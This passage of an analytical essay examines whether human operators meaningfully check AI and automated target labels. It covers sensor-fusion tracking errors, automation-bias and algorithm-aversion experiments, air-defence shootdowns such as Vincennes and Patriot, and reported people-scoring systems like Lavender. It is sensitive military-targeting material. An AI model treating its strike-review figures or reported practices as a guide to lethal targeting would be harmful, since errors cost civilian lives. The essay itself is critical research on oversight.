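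Puscas observes that the interface is a remote operator's only sensory connection to the machine. Someone standing by the road could see that a vehicle had left, but a remote analyst can tell only if the display gives her a time-stamped image from each sensor.

### The right label on the wrong vehicle

Fusion software has to match each new measurement to an object before it can combine anything. It keeps a track for each object, which is a running record of position, movement and identity. In the F-35, Lemons and colleagues explain, an association step first assigns new data to an existing track or treats them as a possible new one. The software then updates the track's position and speed, and its estimate of the object's affiliation, class and type. The paper does not describe a learned classifier at this point, but any system that attaches labels to moving objects needs an association step.

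One kind of association error gives a single object two tracks. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes the Pentagon's testing office on this fault. The radar and the targeting camera detected the same target, but the display showed two. Some pilots switched sensors off to make the extra targets disappear, which the testers called "unacceptable for combat". The National Interest's *F-35* (2018) reported that pilots usually sorted real targets from false ones by asking other pilots. These accounts are now dated, and Lemons and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the last few software versions of the development programme had aimed to remove such clutter.

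Unlike duplicates, confusing two objects may leave nothing odd on the screen. This could happen if the launcher leaves the warehouse and meets a crane lorry at a junction. Tracking software predicts each vehicle's next position and accepts measurements within a zone around it, called a gate. If the vehicles pass 15 metres apart and each gate has a radius of 30 metres, a measurement of either vehicle can fall inside both gates. The software may then assign a measurement of the lorry to the launcher's track, so that the label "missile launcher" follows the lorry.

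No sensor failed in this example, and the classifier labelled the original image correctly. An analyst who opens the track will find a clear picture of a launcher and may correctly judge for herself that the label fits, but the vehicle in the picture is now somewhere else. To catch the error, she needs to compare that picture with a new image from the track's current position. Better classification would help only if the software reclassified the vehicle after the junction and flagged the change.

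### Finding out which sensor mattered

Engineers usually find out what a sensor contributes by switching it off and measuring what gets worse, as Graf describes. The test takes a lot of work, and they have to repeat it for every configuration. It also yields an average over many objects, whereas the analyst wants to know about one. Software could rerun the network on that one object with the radar input blanked, but a network that was not trained on blank radar data may respond unpredictably.

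In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) present a method for splitting a single output into a camera part, a radar part and a remainder. They tested it on networks that detect vehicles for self-driving cars. The method runs the network twice. The first run uses data from both sensors and records how much each unit lets through. The second run holds those settings fixed, so every step is only multiplication and addition and the three parts add up exactly to the output. In one scene, the split showed that the network had detected a vehicle from radar data while the camera part was weak.

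To check the method, the team replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene. The new radar part had a correlation of only 0.05 with the old one, while the camera part stayed the same (correlation 1.00). Under SHAP, a widely used explanation method, the same replacement also changed the camera part, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the original.

The perfect 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because fixing the settings prevents new radar data from affecting the camera part. Those settings came from a run with both sensors, so the original radar data still helped determine how much camera information got through. Park and colleagues also found that the remainder could detect some vehicles by itself. Many recent fusion networks use attention, a technique that multiplies features from one sensor by values computed from another. If a camera value of 3 is multiplied by a radar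 value of 4, there is no correct way to divide the resulting 12 between the two sensors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot assign such terms to one sensor.

Other researchers change the network to keep each sensor's contribution separate. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a network, tested on medical data, that takes in one type of input at a time and gives a probability after each. For the launcher, the display might read 1%, then 10% after the camera, then 57% after the radar. If both sensors respond to the same cylinder, it should read 1%, 10% and 10%. This is much more useful than a bare 0.99, although when sensors overlap, the first one gets all the credit. *Conditional Evidence Reconstruction and Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Diagnosis* (2026) instead adds up the outputs of separate branches,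 each of which uses one input type, a pair or all of them. Nobody can separate the two inputs' contributions within a paired branch.

A sensor's share of the output does not measure the strength of its evidence either. Graf makes this point about position estimates, where two sensors can contribute equally to a very good estimate or to a nearly worthless one. In the invented case, a display would show "camera 50%, radar 50%" whether both likelihood ratios were 11.5 or both were 1.1. Shares also depend on the network's design. *A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared two ways of merging brain scans with clinical records, and the importance assigned to the clinical measurements differed between them although the measurements were the same.

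### People reading fused images

Fox and Houpt, in *The perceptual processing of fused multispectral imagery*, describe research on how people perform with fused displays as relatively limited, with widely varied results. One problem they identify is that many studies compare a fused image with an image from only one sensor. Better performance with the fused image may then come from the fusion method or simply from the extra information.

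Fox and Houpt therefore predicted each person's performance with two sensors from the same person's performance with each sensor alone. Ten people looked at visible-light and thermal images of a person for a quarter of a second and reported which way the person was pointing or, in another task, facing. They saw single images, the two images side by side, or one composite made by software. The main measure was the capacity coefficient:

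C(t) = H_both(t) / (H_visible(t) + H_thermal(t))

H(t) is the amount of mental processing completed by time t, estimated from response times. A value of 1 means that people process each image as efficiently when both are shown as when it is shown alone. In the pointing task, all participants fell below 1 for at least part of the time with both kinds of display, and the shortfall was significantly larger for the composite. In a second experiment, several days of practice with side-by-side images made people faster and more accurate but did not remove the shortfall.

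Fox and Houpt conclude that when two sensors provide mostly the same information, people may do better with one good image. Choosing that image in advance is difficult because participants did better with visible light when judging pointing and with thermal images when judging facing, although the tasks were very similar. When a display includes both sensors, the results support showing them side by side, which also lets an operator notice when they disagree.

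These results apply only partly to the analyst, who has more than a quarter of a second and whose sensors may complement each other more than these did. *Establishment of Human Performance Baseline for Image Fusion Algorithms* comes closer to her task, since its observers identified tracked military vehicles from two infrared bands, shown side by side or in alternation. Both experiments, however, asked people to interpret pictures, with no classifier's label to accept or reject. Tests of people judging a fusion network's label are even harder to find, and Park and colleagues evaluated their method only by calculation, not with operators.

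## Do people notice when a classifier is wrong?

Most experiments on this question show people one picture and one piece of machine advice, which is simpler than the analyst's fused display. But the experimenters know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept wrong labels and reject correct ones. Approval records from the field can't provide these counts, because nobody knows at the time of approval which labels are wrong.

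### Measuring reliance

Suppose the analyst reviews 200 "missile launcher" labels, of which 180 are correct and 20 are wrong. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting the 180 and rejecting the 20, so researchers measure both the share of correct labels a person accepts and the share of wrong labels she rejects.

If the analyst accepts 95% of labels regardless of what the image shows, she approves 171 correct labels and 19 wrong ones. She rejects ten, nine of them correct. The error rate among the 190 labels she approves is 10%, the same as before her review. The review has taken time and stopped one mistake, but it has also lost nine real launchers. Her approval rate might still look reasonable to a supervisor who knows that the classifier is right 90% of the time.

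Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's ability to tell targets from other objects from her readiness to say "target". It uses the hit rate H, the share of real targets she calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of other objects she calls targets:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes about 1.64 and 0.05 becomes about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the analyst cannot tell the two groups apart. Her c is negative if she leans towards answering "target" and positive if she leans against it. Her H (171/180) and F (19/20) are both 0.95, so her d′ is 0 and her c is about −1.64.

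| Reviewer of the 200 labels | Correct labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Wrong share of approvals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 95% of everything | 171 | 19 | 10% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Approves half of everything | 90 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Forms her own view, which is right 80% of the time | 144 | 4 | 2.7% | 1.7 | 0 |

Ordering the analyst to be more careful might only move her from the first row to the second, where she stops more mistakes but also rejects half the launchers. To reach the third row, she needs her own evidence about each vehicle, and her errors must be unrelated to the classifier's. Even then, she rejects 36 real launchers to stop 16 mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to attack a crane lorry than to miss a launcher, which is a value judgement that measuring ability cannot settle.

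Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance, as when the analyst approves a drilling rig as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The analyst would make this second error if she searched only inside the boxes on her screen and missed the second launcher, which had no box.

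### Changing one's mind for a random adviser

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow worthless advice from a machine. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a civilian symbol. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

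A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, each half the time. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, repeating the process 12 times in all. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the participants never learned whether their answers were right.

| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
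| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), rounds these results, saying that people changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases and that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The two-thirds figure is closer to the online group's result than to the students'. The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Since almost everyone kept their answer in the other half, accuracy over all rounds probably fell to about 63% for the students and 53% for the online group.

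Random advice could push accuracy below 50% because there were only two possible answers and participants' first answers were usually right. When the robot disagreed, it was right only if the participant had been wrong, which was 28% of the time for students and 35% online. Someone who always gave way would have had those same scores in those cases.

The participants may have had some sense of when to keep their own answers. If the students' first answers were as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in the others, the figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation does not show the online group keeping correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. This result is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' statistical models, in which people in both experiments were less likely to abandon a correct answer than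 a wrong one.

The people who changed their answers to match the robot's may have been acting reasonably rather than lazily. On a five-point scale, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9. Suppose a participant believes that she is right 65% of the time and the robot 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. The probability that only the robot is right is then 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28, and the probability that only she is right is 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13. By her estimates, the robot is right in 68% of their disagreements, so she should change her answer when they disagree.

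She did not understand the robot's limits. She wrongly believed that it was good at the task, and she had no way to check. She also had little basis for judging independently, because the symbol had gone and she had only her memory of it. People who changed their answers had been less sure of them (about 50 on a scale of 100) than people who kept theirs (about 66).

When the robot happened to agree, participants who kept their answer also became about 16 points more confident, although the agreement contained no information. The robot's appearance mattered little. A box-like machine that gave its verdict as text changed people's answers in 65% of disagreements, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid. An analyst can therefore expect little protection from using a classifier that shows only a box and a number on a screen.

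### Knowing a little about AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI are harder to sway, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. Parts of the image were hidden, and they had seven or ten seconds to judge each aircraft.

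In most of these rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch. There were two possible answers, and the suggestion was randomly right half the time. Participants switched 23% of the time. The suggestion should have differed from the participant's answer in about half of the rounds, so people switched in a little under half of the disagreements. That is less often than in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the practice rounds had given people some idea of their own ability.

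Horowitz and Kahn also measured how familiar people were with AI, how much they knew about it and how much experience they had with it. They then estimated how often people at each level would switch after advice from an algorithm:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
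| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. On this reading, people with no background distrust algorithms, those with a little background trust them too much, and those with a lot come closest to the right level of trust.

The figures only partly support this, because a switch counts the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A group that switches more often may be more gullible or better at accepting corrections. An additional analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance by comparing switches that fixed an error with switches that created one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these switches that fixed an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

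The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people. The average participant scored 0.23 on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly. Skill at the task itself made a similar difference. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. Lessons in recognising vehicles may therefore make the analyst as hard to mislead as lessons about AI would.

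### Refusing good advice

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, can be just as dangerous in targeting. If a classifier correctly labels a vehicle "civilian bus" and the analyst overrules it, the passengers may die.

Some tasks also go better when people leave the machine alone. Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

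*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports experiments for the US Army that produced both kinds of error with nearly the same task. Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" also classified the slides as containing a soldier or not.

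The abstract of *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment with 91 students and 226 slides. The students saw a detector's verdict before answering. The detector was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students' error rate was 0.27 on slides where the detector was wrong and 0.13 where it was right.

These error rates estimate how often a student would rank an empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a slide that did contain one, not the share of answers that were wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated them from the students' answers and confidence ratings. Guessing would give 0.5. A student who ignored the detector should have had about the same error rate in both groups of slides, unless the detector tended to fail on the harder ones. The gap between 0.27 and 0.13 therefore suggests that the detector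 misled students, but they still did much better than guessing when it was wrong. The pattern was the same at every level of reliability, even though the students had been told how accurate their detector was.

In a second set of experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the detector's. After 200 slides, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them a reward of 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar study that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, 67% did so although the detector had made half as many errors.

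The students had little money at stake. If a student errs on 30% of slides and the detector on 15%, choosing oneself costs an average of 75 cents over ten slides, and some people may accept that cost for the satisfaction of relying on themselves. But in one of the experiments, nearly a quarter of the students explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves, so at least some of them did doubt it.

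Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing, arguing that people rely on a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own. But the experiments also differed in what they measured. One recorded answers to individual slides, while the other asked for a single decision about whom to rely on for all of them. Timing also can't explain Holbrook and colleagues' results, since their participants gave their own answers before the robot spoke and still changed their minds more often than not. It seems more likely that people defer to a machine on a single case they are unsure about but refuse to hand over the whole job. An analyst could therefore approve doubtful labels one by one while insisting that she trusts her own judgment more than the software.

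Horowitz and Kahn found a milder preference for people. Participants changed their answers to follow a human analyst more often than an algorithm when the study described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but the reverse was true when it described the adviser as still in testing.

Researchers disagree about how a visible error affects trust. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm system after false alarms. They also describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant and could operate each part by hand or automatically. One part failed periodically, but participants rarely changed how they ran it.

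### Soldiers and trainee officers

Few experiments have used people from the armed forces. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army team put active-duty soldiers at a virtual checkpoint and analysed results from 40 of them. A figure in camouflage approached among civilians, and the soldier had to decide from the uniform's pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, simulated recognition software highlighted the figure with a yellow box or a soft glow. It also wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians.

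The highlights made little difference to how often soldiers confused friend and enemy, or to whether they noticed a person appearing in a nearby window. This is some evidence that highlights don't cause errors of omission, at least when soldiers have one figure to watch at a time. But the experiment didn't test whether soldiers accept wrong labels, because the highlight marked the figure without classifying it as friend or enemy.

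The results are more useful as an example of how readily people say "target". The soldiers mistook 31% of friendly figures for enemies but only 15% of enemies for friends. With H at 0.85 and F at 0.31, d′ is about 1.5 and c about −0.3, so they could tell the sides apart fairly well but leaned towards "enemy". On the most ambiguous uniforms, they were wrong half the time, no better than guessing, and still made more of their errors on friendly figures. Holbrook and colleagues' participants leaned the other way, since they were more willing to change an answer from "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. The difference may come from their briefing, which included pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike.

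An Australian experiment did use wrong labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting a patrol. They watched video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or a camera. The clips had correct labels, wrong labels or no labels. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

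The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear video, the trainees made the correct decision 79% of the time with correct labels and 76% with wrong ones. The team then blurred and darkened the clips for a second group, expecting this group to rely more on the labels, but it made the correct decision 69% of the time with correct labels and 72% with wrong ones. The second group had only 27 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

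Correct labels could have helped in one set of clips, which showed an unusually shaped camera, but they did not significantly improve decisions. When the stranger wore military clothing and the labels were wrong, an estimated 32% of decisions about the camera were correct in clear video and 20% in blurred video, based on the study's statistical model. Most trainees therefore shot a person holding a camera. The trainees were also highly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

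Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed the first mistake. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that the briefing had warned participants that labels could be wrong. The researchers suggest that people may prefer what they see for themselves, and that ignoring a system may be as real a problem as trusting it too much.

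However, this experiment can't show that, because half the labels across the clips were wrong, so they couldn't help a gunner tell a gun from a phone. The trainees who ignored the labels were right to do so, and only a test with mostly correct labels could show whether they would also ignore a good system.

### From the laboratory to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Kahn and colleagues later found that 236 West Point cadets relied on advice more appropriately than 702 comparable members of the public, which weakens that argument. Cadets are not experienced operators either, and only four of the 81 Australian trainees reported any combat experience.

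Experienced crews can also act on a machine's mistakes. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic version followed them more often. They also talked less with one another before deciding. In targeting, several people usually handle a label between the drone and the attack. If each assumes that the software has already checked it, adding more people may add little protection.

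How much people can see probably matters as much as who they are. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on memory alone and usually deferred. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds, and the labels had no measurable effect on them. Horowitz and Kahn's data are consistent with this, since people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder images.

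The comparison is loose because the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and advice, and blurring the Australian clips did not have the expected effect. But the comparison suggests that the analyst will resist a wrong label more easily if she can replay an hour of clear video than if she has only one blurred still. Holbrook and colleagues caution that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats.

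The accuracy of the advice is the least realistic part of these experiments, because no armed force would knowingly field a classifier that is right half the time. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier pooled analyses in which automated aids improved people's performance only above about 70% reliability, though he cautions that this threshold is an average over very different tasks. Random advice and the rates once reported for Project Maven are both well below it.

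Testing people with random advice can show whether they follow a bad system, but not how they treat a good one that occasionally fails. Automation bias may be stronger with the good system, because an operator who rarely sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

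A classifier's mistakes may also come in clusters. The analyst could spend weeks watching open farmland, where nearly every label is correct, and reasonably learn to approve them quickly. If the drone then moves to a town full of long civilian lorries, half the labels may be wrong, but the boxes and scores on her screen could look the same. None of these experiments included such a change, so they do not show how many wrong labels she would approve before noticing it.

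## What does combat experience show about operators' understanding?

Combat involves trained crews, real danger and machines that are usually right, all of which the experiments mostly lacked. The longest record comes from air defence, where software distinguished aircraft from missiles long before drones carried neural networks. Most of this software follows readable rules about speed, height, course and similar measurements. Crews using it have still shot down airliners and allied jets, which suggests that the unreadable weights of neural networks are only part of the problem.

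### Four minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reconstruct the decision from the Pentagon's investigation and later studies. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the American ship USS Stark, whose captain had watched the jet for an hour without firing. The US had since given its captains more freedom to shoot.

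The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Rogers was told that it was descending, although the system showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that was descending. Bode and Watts consider this the apparent source of the error. Similar confusion between tracks can transfer a launcher's label to a lorry. The officer responsible for air defence would have found the mistake by checking the airliner's current track, but did not do so.

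The crew also had little experience of the system's limits. They had never used Aegis in combat, and several senior members of the team were reportedly uncomfortable using computers to do their jobs.

Nobody on the Vincennes had identified the aircraft by sight. The crew inferred that it was hostile because it was heading towards the ship, had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and did not answer radio warnings. The airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the channels that carried the warnings. If an airliner is about as likely as an attacker to stay silent, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and silence should hardly change the odds that the aircraft is hostile.

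Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that it correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. Bode and Watts, citing the Pentagon's report, write that it could not determine aircraft types and that this was left to human judgement. Both agree about the climb, so the altitude is the safer example of correct information that the crew had but misread.

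A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data through a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The ship's specialists recognised the airliner's commercial transponder code at almost the same moment as the Vincennes fired. The data were evidently good enough for the right decision. The Sides had no Aegis, but it was also not one of the two American ships in the gunfight, so the comparison doesn't show that Aegis caused the wrong decision.

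### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Another battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery. Bode and Watts report that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the US Army called "unacceptable". With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been between about 2% and 52%.

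Patriot sorts radar tracks into aircraft and several kinds of missile by their flight profile, point of origin and whether they follow the rules for that airspace. It labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. Designers make the missile profiles broad so that they include real missiles that fly a little slower or at another angle, but a broad profile is also more likely to include a friendly jet.

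The crew looked for other evidence by querying the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but got no reply. The British inquiry listed the condition of the Tornado's IFF equipment among the factors in its loss, along with Patriot's classification criteria and the Patriot crew's training.

A missing IFF reply is better evidence that an aircraft is hostile than an unanswered radio call is, but it is easy to overrate. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 aircraft over a battery are friendly and 2% of friendly transponders fail to answer. About 20 friendly aircraft and at most one hostile aircraft will be silent, so a silent aircraft is about 95% likely to be friendly. The crew would need to know both the failure rate and the mix of traffic to work this out.

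The Army's own beliefs about Patriot were also badly wrong. According to official statistics from the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later found that it had downed fewer than 9%. The figures differ partly because officials counted an interception whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. Operators who learn a system's limits from figures like these will misjudge it, however carefully they study. According to Bode and Watts, the Army became so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it reduced the training and experience of its crews. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

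In automatic mode, Patriot can fire without further human action once the operator has set it to "ready", and the operator has a few seconds to veto the launch. But Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Those operators had the same formal power as the analyst in the invented case, because Patriot would not have fired without their approval.

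The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues also cite criticism that the Army's training consisted of "rote drills" and taught crews to trust the system without question. This looks like automation bias outside the laboratory, although investigators cannot rerun the engagement without the system's label to see what the crew would have done.

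### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

Aegis and Patriot can both do anything from simply displaying tracks to firing by themselves. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them:

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine preferred decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Left largely to the system | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
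| Training | Criticised for rote drills | Warned that parts of the system could fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong labels | A crew misread correct data |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can build automation bias into its procedures, and that a preference for human decisions has its own dangers. Their case is convincing for the Army, because its guidance, training and crews' behaviour all support it. The case for the Navy is weaker. It depends on a single disaster, and the training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster.

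The manual also warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and recommends sending aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, it tells crews to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor could therefore understand that the equipment is unreliable and still have to treat a contact as an enemy because it did not reply correctly.

After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the Air Force before they could fire. This gave them a second opinion from people with a wider view of the air traffic. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for many years, said the rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for crews to ask first.

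### Has the operator's control lost its substance?

Bode and Watts argue from these cases, and from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations. They mean that operators cannot deliberate at the speed of the system, and that each upgrade over the decades has left them with less to decide. Several short-range systems in the catalogue reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Operators now supervise a process they seldom influence, yet they have to understand it well enough to step in when something unusual happens.

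In their view, control over a particular attack requires an operator who understands the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and who can scrutinise the system's decision instead of trusting it too much. They object to explanations that stop at "human error", because these blame the person at the bottom of the chain for failing at a job that the designers made nearly impossible.

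The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020, which killed 176 people, fits this argument well. Iran had just attacked bases housing American troops and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander later said that air defence units had received repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and that the operator of a short-range Tor-M1 launcher mistook the airliner for one. By the Iranian account, the operator could not reach his superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide.

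The Tor launcher was probably not connected to the wider radar network, so its crew lacked a full picture of civilian traffic. Knowing how the Tor's software worked would not have given them that picture. The Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, also seems to have operated without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Above all, both crews lacked independent evidence about the target.

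The argument fits the Vincennes less well. Its crew had four minutes and the correct altitude on a screen, and a simple check would have removed their main reason for alarm. The six-second figures also describe automatic modes meant for incoming missiles, where a person deciding each shot might well be too slow. An analyst looking at a parked vehicle usually has more time, unless her commanders choose to give her less. Bode and Watts have a strong case about decisions that take seconds, but it doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who approves a machine's label.

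### Correct decisions that nobody records

Inquiries follow disasters, so they mostly study crews that failed. Suppose a system wrongly labels 200 friendly aircraft as threats during a campaign, and crews catch 198 of the mistakes. Investigators will examine the two shootdowns, in both of which the crew accepted a wrong label. Their reports could read the same if the system had made only two mistakes and the crews had caught neither, even though the crews' success rate would be 99% in the first case and 0% in the second.

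The captain of the Sides is a rare example of correct restraint in the historical record, and his decision was recorded only because another ship, the Vincennes, fired. If the Vincennes had also held back, the airliner would have crossed the strait safely and nobody would have written a report. Patriot's figure of two in 11 has the same gap, because it covers only the occasions when a battery fired, not those when an operator saw a threatening symbol and decided not to fire.

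Accidents can show how a failure happens, and that it can happen to trained people, but not how often operators fail. Judging crews by accidents alone overstates how often they fail if they also caught some mistakes, and there is usually no record of how many they caught. In attacks on ground targets, the mistakes they didn't catch can go unrecorded too. When a crew shoots down an airliner or an allied jet, others notice that the aircraft is missing. But if an analyst approves a crane lorry as a missile launcher and the strike burns it beyond recognition, the records may list one destroyed launcher.

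### Lavender and the scoring of people

Reports of "AI targeting" in recent wars cover very different tools. An image classifier labels a visible object, so the analyst can compare the label "missile launcher" with the picture. Other systems score people, using data such as phone records and contacts to estimate whether someone belongs to an armed group. A photograph can't show membership, and even the training examples are earlier judgements by intelligence staff. Chatbots can sort or summarise intelligence reports, and users have to check the result against the originals.

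The best-known reported system for scoring people is Lavender, which the journalist Yuval Abraham described in +972 Magazine in April 2024. His account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct.

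If this is accurate, the officers knew something about the system's limits. A 10% error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. But the officers had little idea why the system had marked a particular man, and confirming that he was male would not distinguish a militant from a civil defence worker or from someone with a militant's name. The 10% figure is also less objective than an error rate for vehicles, because it depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

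The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, but the officers claim that analysts did much less in practice. Both sides accept that a tool for organising information about suspected militants existed. The review times and the error rate come only from the anonymous officers.

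### A thousand targets in a day

Less is known about the American use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that in the first 24 hours, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to "help identify" almost 1,000 targets. That is about one target every 86 seconds, which seems uncomfortably close to the 20 seconds in the Lavender account.

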